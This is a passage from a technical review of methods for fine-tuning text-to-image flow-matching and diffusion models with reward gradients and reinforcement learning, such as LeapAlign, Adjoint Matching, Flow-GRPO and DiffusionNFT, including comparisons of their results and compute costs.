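In each update, the generator first makes a picture in the ordinary way, with 25 steps and no stored activations. Liang and colleagues then choose two of the times it passed through, k > j, at random and connect them to the image by two leaps, one from x_k to x_j and one from x_j to x₀. The leaps are only estimates and miss the latents that the sampler really produced. A "latent connector" corrects each of them:

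x_j = x̂_j + sg(x_j − x̂_j)

The right-hand side equals the actual latent x_j but has the derivative of the estimate x̂_j, because the stop-gradient makes the correction a constant. A second connector does the same at x₀, so the learned score is computed on the actual image while the gradient passes back through only two network calls.

Differentiating the two leaps gives

dx₀/dθ = −j · ∂v_θ(x_j)/∂θ − (k − j) · ∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ + α · j(k − j) · ∂v_θ(x_j)/∂x_j · ∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ

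The first two terms are the single-step gradients, the direct effects of the weights on the velocities at x_j and x_k. The last term, the nested gradient, arises because a change in the velocity at x_k moves x_j, and the network then predicts a different velocity there. This term contains the formula's only Jacobian, so its size is the hardest to control.

The discount factor α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives the true derivative of the two leaps. To apply the discount, Liang and colleagues replace the network's input x_j with α · x_j + (1 − α) · sg(x_j), which has the same value but passes back only a fraction α of the gradient. The two terms that involve x_k can be combined into

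−(k − j) · [I − α · j · ∂v_θ(x_j)/∂x_j] · ∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix. With α = 0, the bracket is I, which is DRTune's assumption that a change in x_j passes unaltered into the final image. With α = 1, the bracket is the full Jacobian of the second leap. Intermediate values give a weighted average of the two.

Liang and colleagues trained all the weights of FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, for 300 updates on HPSv2.1. An α of 0.3 worked best, while an α of 1 gave longer gradients and worse results. The best run scored 0.4092 on test prompts, compared with 0.3882 for DRTune and 0.3078 for the original model.

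The nested gradient explains little of that lead, since LeapAlign still scored 0.4064 without it. The remaining 0.0028 may be due to chance. The training loss stops rewarding a picture once its score passes a threshold, normally 0.55, and Liang and colleagues also tried 0.75 and 0.95. With average scores near 0.41, hardly any picture can have reached 0.75, so the runs with those two higher thresholds should have been almost equivalent. Their test scores were 0.4091 and 0.4023, which suggests that chance alone can produce differences larger than 0.0028.

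The evidence for training early steps is stronger, but also mixed. The GenEval benchmark automatically checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Training on prompts of this kind raised FLUX.1-dev's overall score from 65% to 74% with LeapAlign and to 71% with DRTune. LeapAlign also raised accuracy on positions from 19.5% to 30%. When Liang and colleagues chose k and j only from the later half of sampling, GenEval results were worse. Wang and colleagues trained on general prompts instead and found a different order, with DRaFT-LV at 68.3%, LeapAlign at 67.4% and DRTune at 66.8%. Training the early steps apparently matters most when the training prompts specify layout.

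### The mismatch between predicted and real latents

The connectors that make LeapAlign possible also introduce an error, which Wang and colleagues analyse. At the end of the second leap, the method multiplies the gradient of the learned score at the real picture x₀ by the derivative of the estimate x̂₀ with respect to the weights. If the estimate puts the horse's head where the real picture has sky, the gradient for sky adjusts the weights that control the head.

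The size of the error depends on the distance between x₀ and x̂₀, which tends to be largest when a single velocity covers a long stretch of a curved path. Liang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and gave less weight to updates whose leaps landed far from the real latents. In a LeapAlign run that Wang and colleagues monitored, very large distances still coincided with a collapse of the reward. This fits the analysis but doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the collapse.

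Wang and colleagues remove the mismatch by rebuilding the real path instead of leaping over it. The generator first samples a picture in N steps without storing activations, and saves every latent x_i and velocity v_i. The final latent is the starting noise minus the sum of all the velocities, each multiplied by its step size h_i:

x₀ = x_N − Σ_i h_i · v_i

Training then recomputes a few randomly chosen velocities with gradients, using the saved latents as fixed inputs, and treats the others as constants. The recomputed velocities have the same values as the saved ones, so the sum is exactly the real x₀ and needs no connector. Its derivative is

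dx₀/dθ = −Σ_{i in A} h_i · ∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ

where A is the set of chosen steps. Memory grows with the size of A rather than with the number of sampling steps. Wang and colleagues call this variant FlowBP-Sparse. It makes the endpoint exact but not the gradient, because the formula has no nested terms and so omits all the network's reactions to its earlier output, as DRTune does. A second variant, FlowBP-Bridge, adds one discounted nested term. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps and its connectors, but fits a polynomial through several velocities in each leap, so that the estimates land closer to the real latents.

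ReFL and DRTune normally apply the learned score to a one-step prediction of the final image. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the real final image and applied the score to that instead, leaving the rest of each method unchanged. On FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993 for ReFL and from 0.3920 to 0.4004 for DRTune. Four other learned measures of quality and preference, not used in training, also rose for both methods. The gains are small but consistent, and they support the concern about rating blurred predictions.

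Comparisons between complete methods are harder to interpret. On FLUX.1-dev, LeapAlign scored 0.4063, FlowBP-Sparse 0.4081, FlowBP-Bridge 0.4119 and FlowBP-Lagrange 0.4134. On the newer FLUX.2-Klein-base, Sparse scored 0.438, Bridge 0.439 and Lagrange 0.432. FlowBP-Sparse at least matched LeapAlign on both models without any nested gradient, so how steps affect one another seems to matter less than scoring the right image and covering enough of the path.

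### Adjoint Matching: fine-tuning as a control problem

None of these methods includes a KL penalty in its basic form, and DRaFT's images become less varied as training continues. Adjoint Matching (Domingo-Enrich et al.) is instead designed to reach the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which is the old distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

They treat sampling as a process in continuous time. Their clock starts at t = 0 with noise and ends at t = 1 with the image, the reverse of the convention above:

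dX_t = [b(X_t, t) + σ(t) · u(X_t, t)] dt + σ(t) dB_t

The function b is the drift of the pretrained model, which moves the latent towards an image. The term dB_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ(t) sets its strength. The control u is the change that fine-tuning makes to the drift. Stochastic optimal control is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best u, here the one that minimises

E[½ ∫ |u(X_t, t)|² dt − r(X₁)]

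The integral penalizes steering, and r(X₁) is the learned score of the final image multiplied by a constant λ. For a given starting noise, the expected penalty equals the KL divergence between the new and old distributions over sampling paths, so λ corresponds to 1/β.

Optimizing the images for a given starting noise can bias the overall distribution. Suppose there are only two starting noises, A and B, each with probability ½. A always leads to an image with a score of 0, and B to one with a score of 1. With λ = 1, the desired distribution gives the better image a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73%. But the better image stays at 50%, because fine-tuning cannot change how often the sampler draws A or B, and the penalty prevents A from leading to an image that it never produced before.

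In general, the solution of the control problem is

p*(X₀, X₁) = p_pre(X₀, X₁) · exp(r(X₁) + V(X₀))

V(X₀) = −log E[exp(r(X₁)) | X₀]

where the average in V is over images from the pretrained model. The unwanted factor exp(V(X₀)) cancels the advantage of starting noises that lead to good images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

They remove it by making the final image independent of the starting noise. In the example, if A and B each led to either image with equal probability, fine-tuning could raise the better image to 73% from both. A sampler has this property if it adds so much noise early on that it forgets where it started. For a straight-line flow-matching model, their "memoryless" schedule is

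σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t

which is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. In practice, they shift it slightly to avoid dividing by zero. The pretrained drift changes along with the noise, so the distribution of images from the original model stays the same. Fine-tuning has to use this schedule, but afterwards the trained velocities also work in the usual sampler without added noise.

Finding the best control still requires the gradient of the learned score at every time t. The adjoint ã(t) carries this information. It starts at the image and follows a differential equation backwards:

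ã(1) = −∂r/∂x(X₁)

dã/dt = −ã(t) · ∂b/∂x(X_t, t)

The minus sign in the first line appears because the control problem is a minimisation. Solving the equation in small steps multiplies ã by one Jacobian after another, much like the recursion for g_t in DRaFT, but here the Jacobians belong to the frozen pretrained model. The exact adjoint of the current model has additional terms that depend on u. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these terms average to zero at the optimum and drop them to get the "lean" adjoint, which saves computation and can reduce noise.

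The weights then learn by regression. The loss at each time is the squared difference between the control and its target:

|u(X_t, t) + σ(t) · ã(t)|²

A stop-gradient holds X_t and ã(t) fixed, so each step needs only its own activations, and no gradient passes between steps through the trainable network. The lean adjoint is not the exact gradient during training, but the expected loss has zero slope only at the optimal control. This guarantee assumes a perfect pretrained model and continuous time, and real training satisfies neither condition exactly.

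Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested Adjoint Matching with ImageReward, another score learned from human preferences, and compared it with DRaFT-1 after about the same training time. With λ = 12,500 and sampling without noise, the two scored nearly the same on HPSv2, at 24.49 and 24.37. Adjoint Matching's images matched the text better and scored 37 for variety, compared with 27 for DRaFT-1 and 57 for the original model. Plain backpropagation on the same control problem reached only 19.73 on HPSv2, so regressing on the lean adjoint made a large difference.

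Solving the adjoint equation over the whole path is slow on large models. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*) measured 345 seconds per update on FLUX.2-Klein with 20 sampling steps. Restricting the adjoint to the last step cut this to 32 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for DRaFT-1. It also raised the HPSv2 score from 0.382 to 0.413, so a shorter backward path can train better here, as it can in DRaFT.

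Guo and colleagues explain this with a one-dimensional Gaussian example, in which the best control is strongest in the later half of sampling if the starting noise is more spread out than the data. They also say that errors build up when the adjoint equation is solved over the full path. Their version uses a deterministic sampler, which avoids the very large early noise of the memoryless schedule and, by their account, converges much faster. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues had introduced that noise to make their method converge to the exact reweighted distribution, which the deterministic version no longer does.

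## How does reinforcement learning train a generator from a single number?

The same basic RL algorithms train text and image generators, but image generators need extra machinery to supply the probabilities.

### REINFORCE and PPO

REINFORCE updates the weights using the likelihood-ratio estimate of the gradient, averaged over a batch of scored outputs. The trainer then discards the batch, because the estimate is valid only for outputs of the current generator. Black and colleagues note that this allows only one update per round of sampling, which is wasteful when each image takes 50 denoising steps.

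Importance sampling makes old outputs reusable. Let p_old be the generator that produced the batch and p_θ the generator a few updates later. Multiplying each output's contribution by the ratio

ρ = p_θ(x) / p_old(x)

corrects for the difference on average, so an output that has become twice as probable counts twice. If the two generators drift far apart, however, a few outputs with enormous ratios dominate the estimate.

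PPO (proximal policy optimization) discourages this drift by maximising

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A)

Here A is the output's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With δ = 0.2, the objective for a good output rises until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so the output stops influencing the weights. For a bad output, the objective is flat once ρ falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when an update has moved the ratio in the wrong direction. If a good output's ratio has dropped to 0.5, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pushes the output's probability back up.

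PPO usually also trains a value function, or critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished output, such as the first half of a sentence. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline. The critic can give each token its own advantage, but it takes up memory and is hard to train well. Black and colleagues left it out of DDPO and instead subtracted a running average of each prompt's past rewards.

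Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, compared REINFORCE with this critic-free PPO on Stable Diffusion 2. They report that PPO keeps the current generator, a reference copy and the learned score in memory, while REINFORCE needs no reference copy. The memory saving depends on the implementation, because a PPO trainer that records each sample's probability during generation can compute ρ without the copy. PPO's advantage is that it can make several updates from each batch. In the paper's experiments, PPO without clipping was less stable and ended with lower rewards.

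### Comparing outputs for the same prompt

A running average mixes rewards from older and newer versions of the generator. The alternative is to generate K outputs for each prompt and compare their rewards. A leave-one-out baseline subtracts from each reward the average of the other K − 1, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

Gupta and colleagues combined this baseline with PPO's ratio and clipping and called the result LOOP. They tested it on the T2I-CompBench benchmark, which checks whether objects in a picture have the requested attributes, and used the benchmark's own measures as rewards. The table gives average rewards on prompts not used in training.

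| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| REINFORCE | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| PPO | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP, K = 2 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP, K = 4 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

PPO beat REINFORCE on all three attributes. The baseline made a clear difference only for texture, although Gupta and colleagues report that it improved rewards during training. LOOP's lead at K = 4 is large, but some of it comes from extra computation. The methods used the same number of prompts, but LOOP generated four pictures for each prompt and took longer to train. Peak memory was similar for PPO and LOOP.

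GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares outputs within a group. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a critic-free variant of PPO. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − average) / standard deviation

Suppose four pictures of a horse receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.224.

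| Reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the group average | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Minus the average of the other three | −0.40 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The second and third rows differ only by a factor of 4/3, which can be offset by changing the learning rate. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change, because it removes the scale of the rewards. Four pictures with rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 would get exactly the same advantages, even if differences that small were only noise in the learned score.

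Gupta and colleagues left out the division, citing evidence from language models that it can hurt. LOOP did slightly better than GRPO in a small test on the aesthetic score, but GRPO became the usual starting point for work on image generators.

### One number for every token or denoising step

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so multiplying it by the advantage gives every token the same weight. If a 500-token answer has an advantage of 1.34, the update pushes up the probability of all 500 tokens, including any that made the answer worse. PPO and GRPO also compute and clip a separate ratio for each token.

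DDPO treats denoising steps in the same way, using the Gaussian draw at each one:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t) + σ_t · z

Here μ_θ(x_t) is the mean that the network predicts for the next latent, σ_t is a fixed noise level, and z is a set of standard normal numbers. In the language of RL, the latent x_t is the state, the next latent is the action, and the reward is zero until the last step. The log-probability of the action is

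log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = −|x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t)|² / (2σ_t²) + constant

and its derivative is

d log p_θ/dθ = (dμ_θ/dθ) · z/σ_t

This derivative involves a single network call with x_t held fixed, so no derivative passes from one step to another. The trainer can therefore process the steps one at a time and avoid the exploding gradients that come from long backward chains.

Clipping needs more care when an output has many steps, because the ratios multiply. If every ratio in a 50-step path rose to 1.2, the whole path would become about 9,100 times as probable. Gupta and colleagues set δ to 0.0001, which corresponds to an increase of 0.5% for the whole path.

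Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, a simpler method that treats the whole picture as one action. It trains the generator on its own pictures with the ordinary denoising loss, giving high-scoring pictures more weight. The denoising loss only approximates the picture's log-probability, whereas DDPO uses the exact probability of each denoising step. DDPO did much better, even when reward-weighted regression ran for several rounds.

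### Making a deterministic sampler random

With the deterministic sampler of a flow-matching model, DDPO has no random draw z to reinforce and no useful step probability for the ratio ρ. In May 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, both solved the problem by adding noise to the sampler and correcting for it. For a step of size h, the new rule is

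x_{t−h} = x_t − h · v_θ(x_t) − h · (σ_t²/2t) · ε̂ + σ_t · √h · z

where ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v_θ(x_t) is the model's estimate of the noise in the current latent. The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes a little more of the estimated noise, and the fourth adds fresh noise. With small steps, these two changes balance, and the latents at every noise level keep the distribution they had before. Each step is now Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so GRPO can use it.

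Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a · √(t/(1 − t)). The memoryless schedule of Adjoint Matching has the same form, with a = √2. With a = 0.1, the pictures in a group differed too little and the reward rose slowly. Learning sped up as a increased to 0.7, did not improve further at 1.0, and failed when the noise was strong enough to ruin the pictures.

Flow-GRPO can also train on rougher pictures. Generating them in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, and the trained model still used 40 steps afterwards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95%, using a reward that came from an object detector and fixed rules, not from a learned score. Some of the skill generalised, since training on prompts with two to four objects raised the model's accuracy on prompts with five or six from 13% to 48%.

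In DanceGRPO, all the pictures in a group start from the same noise. Xue, Wu and colleagues report that separate starting noises made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. Sharing the noise also makes sense statistically, because the generator cannot change how the starting noise is distributed, so a picture that scores well because of a lucky start adds only random error to the update. With a shared start, differences in reward come from the later draws, which training can influence.

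They trained on a subset of the denoising steps and used more than 10,000 prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO. When they used several learned scores, they computed an advantage for each and added the advantages, so that a score with a wide range would not dominate the others.

The method has spread quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists applications to video, 3D objects and speech enhancement. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which cleans up noisy speech, makes only a window of early steps random and trains only those. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion to a random sampler.

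### Which step deserves the credit?

All these methods give every step in generating a picture the same advantage. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can reward mistakes. An early step may give an object the wrong colour and a later step may correct it. If the finished picture scores well, the update reinforces both steps. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows sampled paths in which a step lowers the expected quality of the picture but receives a large positive advantage because the path ends well.

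The basic policy gradient remains unbiased in such cases. Over many samples, harmful draws turn up more often in pictures that score below average, and the undeserved rewards cancel. But the coarse credit adds variance, because each step's signal is mixed with the effects of the random draws at all the other steps. The trainer therefore needs more pictures to find out which draws helped.

Both teams respond by estimating how much each step improved the picture. From every intermediate latent, they finish the picture with the deterministic sampler and score the result. The gain of a step is the score after it minus the score before it:

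g_t = r_{t−1} − r_t

Here r_t is the score of the picture completed from x_t. The gains add up to the final score minus the score of the picture completed from the starting noise. If r_t equalled the average final score over all the ways the random sampler could continue from x_t, the gain would be exactly the step's advantage, and the method would reduce variance without adding bias. One deterministic completion is only a rough substitute for that average. Tong and colleagues worry that a gain can miss delayed effects. When a step reverses a run of changes that went against the path's overall trend, they replace its gain with a reward that includes later changes.

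Savani and colleagues used five extra network calls to complete the picture from each latent, which adds about 50 calls to a 10-step path, and every completion also had to be scored. Measured in training hours, their method still learned faster than Flow-GRPO in three of four settings. After training with PickScore, its GenEval accuracy was 71%, compared with 68% for Flow-GRPO, when both used classifier-free guidance. This guidance amplifies the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Without it, both reached 60%. The gains were largest in the early steps, and the method learned more slowly when normalisation gave every step equal weight.

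The same study found that Flow-GRPO's random sampler leaves visible noise in the images, which makes a score trained on clean images less reliable. A different random sampler improved both methods.

### Reusing old pictures

PPO's ratio allows a few updates on each batch of pictures, but GRPO trainers normally discard the pictures after that. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the best ones in a buffer, with at most one denoising path per prompt. When a stored prompt comes up again, one picture in the group comes from the buffer and the generator makes the rest.

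The stored path came from a much older generator, p_off. Putting p_off in the denominator of PPO's ratio would correct for the mismatch, but clipping would then depend on how far the generator has moved from p_off instead of from p_old, the generator at the start of the current round. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, clipping removed more than 40% of the reused samples. They kept the ordinary ratio instead and multiplied the stored path's whole contribution by p_old(path)/p_off(path), which reduced the clipped share to 11.8%.

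The last denoising steps caused a separate problem. As σ_t approaches zero, the Gaussian becomes so narrow that a tiny change in the predicted mean changes the probability enormously, so Zhang and colleagues leave out these steps for reused paths. On average, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final results with 34.2% of the training steps. The correction accounts for the change of generator but not for storing only the highest-scoring pictures, so some bias probably remains.

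### Reweighting the ordinary training loss

Two recent methods return to the idea behind reward-weighted regression and need no step probabilities. They take a finished picture x₀, mix it with new noise ε as in pretraining, and have the network predict the velocity ε − x₀. The reward determines whether the update makes this prediction better or worse. Any sampler can generate the pictures, including a fast deterministic one, and the trainer doesn't have to store the denoising path.

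The original form of reward-weighted regression had no negative weights, so it could only imitate good pictures to a greater or lesser degree. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, report that training on good pictures alone led to collapse. Their method turns each picture's advantage into a weight w between 0 and 1, where an average picture gets ½. It then minimises

w · |v⁺ − (ε − x₀)|² + (1 − w) · |v⁻ − (ε − x₀)|²

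v⁺ = (1 − k) · v_old + k · v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + k) · v_old − k · v_θ

where v_old is the prediction of the generator that made the pictures, and k is a constant. The velocity v⁻ is a mirror image of v⁺ on the other side of v_old. Moving v⁻ towards a bad picture therefore moves v_θ away from it. Differentiating the loss with respect to v_θ makes the effect clearer:

2k(2w − 1) · [v_old − (ε − x₀)] + 2k² · (v_θ − v_old)

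The first term is the old generator's prediction error multiplied by 2w − 1, which is positive for good pictures and negative for bad ones. The second term pulls the new generator back towards the old one, which limits how far a bad picture can push it away.

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, use an even simpler loss. They multiply the ordinary flow-matching error by the advantage and add a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

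A · |v_θ − (ε − x₀)|² + β · |v_θ − v_ref|²

They also explain why this could learn faster than DDPO. In an idealised setting with very small steps, they prove that DDPO's step probabilities give the same training loss, but with a noisier target. DDPO teaches the network to predict the next latent, which still contains noise, while pretraining teaches it to predict the clean image. Both targets are correct on average, but the noisy one has higher variance. To test this without rewards, they pretrained small image models with each target, and the models trained on the noisy target took longer to reach the same quality.

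Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium much faster than Flow-GRPO did. DiffusionNFT reached a GenEval score of 98% within 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Advantage Weighted Matching matched Flow-GRPO's results with 19 times less GPU time on text rendering and 35 times less on PickScore. On FLUX, the reductions were smaller, at 8.5 and 6.8 times respectively. The cleaner target probably explains only part of these speed-ups, because both methods also train without classifier-free guidance, which normally requires a second prediction at each step, and can use more efficient samplers.

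## Which way needs fewer samples and less computing?

In the first direct comparison, generators trained with reward gradients learned more than 200 times faster than those trained with RL. The advantage over current RL methods is much smaller, and its size depends on which resource researchers measure.

### Four kinds of cost

A reward query is one call to the learned score, and a generated sample is one finished picture. Accelerator hours are the total time that GPUs or TPUs spend on a run, added up across all of them. Memory determines whether the run fits on the available hardware. These quantities can vary separately. For instance, DRaFT-LV with two repetitions makes three reward queries per generated picture, one for the picture and one for each re-noised copy.

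Black and colleagues plotted their results against reward queries because evaluating the reward is the limiting factor in many practical applications. This is true when people do the rating, but a learned score usually takes little computing compared with the generator. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, timed each component of an RL run on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40 denoising steps and two learned scores, one of them a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Generating 864 pictures and training on them took an estimated 1,587 seconds, of which the two scores accounted for 47 seconds, or 3%.

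Training with the gradient of a learned score can also take less time per picture. RL on all 40 steps calls the network 40 times to generate a picture, then 40 more times, each with a backward pass, to train on it. DRaFT-1 also needs 40 calls for generation, but only one backward pass through the network and one through the decoder and the learned score. The H200 timings imply roughly 0.6 seconds per picture for DRaFT-1 and 1.8 seconds for RL. Backpropagating through the whole chain removes this advantage, because with checkpointing it needs as many forward and backward passes as RL.

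### The comparisons of 2023

The factor of 200 comes from Clark and colleagues' experiment with the 45 animal prompts, where they plotted the LAION aesthetic score against the number of reward queries. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 queries. Black and colleagues gave them this result after re-running the experiment, because their original implementation of the aesthetic score had a bug. If the factor of 200 refers to queries, as the plot suggests, a reward-gradient method needed about 250 queries to match DDPO, or some 60 updates with four pictures each. A complete DRaFT run on this task generated 8,000 pictures over 2,000 updates and took about 1.5 hours on four TPUs.

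The task was easy for reward gradients. Black and colleagues observed that DDPO raised the rating by turning naturalistic images into artistic drawings. The same change of style works for all 45 animals, so a precise gradient from a few pictures is enough to find it. Clark and colleagues needed much more training, 160,000 pictures and 128 TPU hours, when they used human preference scores and varied prompts.

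Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) also compared a reward-gradient method, AlignProp, with DDPO in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of denoising steps between 0 and 50, because backpropagating through all 50 made the model generate the same image for every prompt within two epochs. The researchers report that on Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp reached higher rewards than the RL alternatives in fewer training steps, and that people preferred its images.

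For AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that ordinary backpropagation through a chain of 50 steps would need about 1 terabyte of GPU memory. Training low-rank adapters instead of the full weights halved this. Checkpointing then reduced it from 512 to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU, but doubled the computation per training step. Counting only training steps therefore understates AlignProp's computation, although it may still use less in total because it needs fewer steps.

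RL doesn't need these measures and doesn't have to store the learned score's activations. Avoiding that storage matters more as learned scores become vision-language models with billions of parameters. But RL usually has to keep every picture's intermediate latents until training has used them.

### Reward gradients against GRPO on FLUX

DDPO is no longer the best RL method to compare with. Liang and colleagues tested LeapAlign on FLUX.1-dev against DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, a GRPO variant that adds noise to only some of the denoising steps. They downloaded the official trained models for both GRPO methods and trained the reward-gradient models themselves, writing their own code for DRaFT-LV and DRTune. The table gives average scores on 400 test prompts, with four pictures per prompt. An asterisk marks a score that the method trained on.

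| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward (text match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.308 | 22.79 | 1.05 | 3.451 |
| MixGRPO | 0.369* | 23.52* | 1.62* | 3.439 |
| ReFL | 0.385* | 23.63 | 1.35 | 3.479 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.386* | 23.64 | 1.34 | 3.487 |
| DRTune | 0.388* | 23.52 | 1.36 | 3.479 |
| LeapAlign | 0.409* | 23.71 | 1.51 | 3.498 |

MixGRPO comes first only on ImageReward, one of the three scores it was trained on. LeapAlign, ReFL and DRaFT-LV all beat it on PickScore without having trained on that score. The comparison on HPSv2.1 is less fair to MixGRPO, which had to balance HPSv2.1 against two other scores.

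DanceGRPO trained on HPSv2.1 alone, like the reward-gradient methods, so it makes a cleaner comparison. On HPSv3, a newer preference score that none of the methods trained on, the original model scored 13.50, DanceGRPO 14.83, ReFL 15.51 and LeapAlign 15.77. DanceGRPO also scored lower than ReFL and LeapAlign on ImageReward, at 1.23, and on UnifiedReward's measure of text match, at 3.466. These are all learned measures of preference or quality and may share some of HPSv2.1's biases.

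Liang and colleagues trained the methods on the same prompt set for the same number of updates. LeapAlign's 300 updates used 64 images each, or 19,200 in total. A GRPO update can use a different number of images and take much longer, so the results measure progress per update, not per image or per hour.

For the GenEval benchmark, Liang and colleagues trained the GRPO models themselves, using HPSv2.1 and prompts about objects and layout. MixGRPO scored 72.3% overall, between DRTune's 71% and LeapAlign's 74%. LeapAlign did better than MixGRPO at giving objects the right attributes (66% against 56%) and positioning them (30% against 24%), while MixGRPO did better at counting (80% against 72.5%). These differences are small compared with the effect of training directly on an object check. Flow-GRPO reached 95% that way, on a different model.

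Wang and colleagues later re-ran the reward-gradient methods with their own implementations but did not test any RL methods. On FLUX.1-dev, LeapAlign's lead over ReFL on HPSv2.1 fell from 0.024 to 0.013, and ReFL scored slightly higher on PickScore. On FLUX.2-Klein-base, ReFL also led on HPSv2.1, 0.4272 to 0.4246. LeapAlign's advantage over older reward-gradient methods is therefore uncertain. This uncertainty does not affect the comparison between reward-gradient methods and DanceGRPO, because ReFL also beat DanceGRPO in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

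### What the GPU hours bought

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, measured the GPU hours each method used to train FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, with NVIDIA H20 GPUs for every method. Five trained annotators then rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts. The human column shows how often they judged a picture excellent overall.

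| Method | GPU hours | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 67.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.18 | 63.6% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 58.5% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 66.5% | 29.4% |

In runs by Shen and colleagues, DanceGRPO took 30 times as many GPU hours as ReFL and 20 times as many as DRaFT-LV to reach nearly the same HPSv2.1 score. This is the most direct evidence that a large gap in computing remained after the move from DDPO to GRPO. But all three methods raised the score by less than 0.01, whereas Liang and colleagues raised it by up to 0.10. *BranchGRPO* (2025) reports a score of 0.360 for DanceGRPO on FLUX. These runs therefore cover only a small part of the improvement that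 either way of training can achieve, and the ratio of GPU hours might differ at higher scores.

In the human ratings, however, none of the three methods produced excellent pictures more often than the original model did. SRPO, developed by Shen and colleagues, is also a reward-gradient method, but it scores each picture twice, once with a desirable keyword added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one, and trains on the difference. It did not raise the ordinary HPSv2.1 score, yet people rated its pictures excellent more than five times as often as the original model's. In this experiment, the choice of reward affected quality far more than the choice between gradients and RL.

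### Pairs of pictures instead of a gradient

McAllister and colleagues developed finite-difference flow optimisation, which uses only numerical rewards but makes better use of them than GRPO does. It generates pictures in pairs that share a prompt and starting noise. The sampler then replaces about 0.25% of the remaining noise with fresh noise at each step, so the two pictures keep much the same layout but differ in their details.

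Let x and x′ be the two finished latents, with Δx = x′ − x and ΔR = r(x′) − r(x). The method computes

direction = ΔR · Δx / |Δx|²

where |Δx|² is the mean squared difference. This direction always points towards the better picture, since ΔR is negative if x′ is the worse one. Training then shifts the predicted velocities at all 40 steps of both paths so that sampling moves that way. A clipping rule similar to PPO's limits the size of the change.

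Suppose the two pictures show the same horse with different manes, and the second scores higher. The update pushes every denoising step towards the second mane. Flow-GRPO instead pushes each step towards the random noise that the sampler added at that step. According to McAllister and colleagues, nearly half of Flow-GRPO's individual pushes may lower the reward, although their average raises it.

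For a small Δx, the difference in reward is approximately the slope of the score along Δx times the length of Δx. The formula then gives, up to a constant, the part of the score's gradient that lies along the line between the two pictures. Like the likelihood-ratio estimate for a linear score, it measures the slope in only one direction per comparison, but this direction comes from two realistic pictures instead of arbitrary noise.

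For a simplified version that perturbs a single latent, McAllister and colleagues derive the average result:

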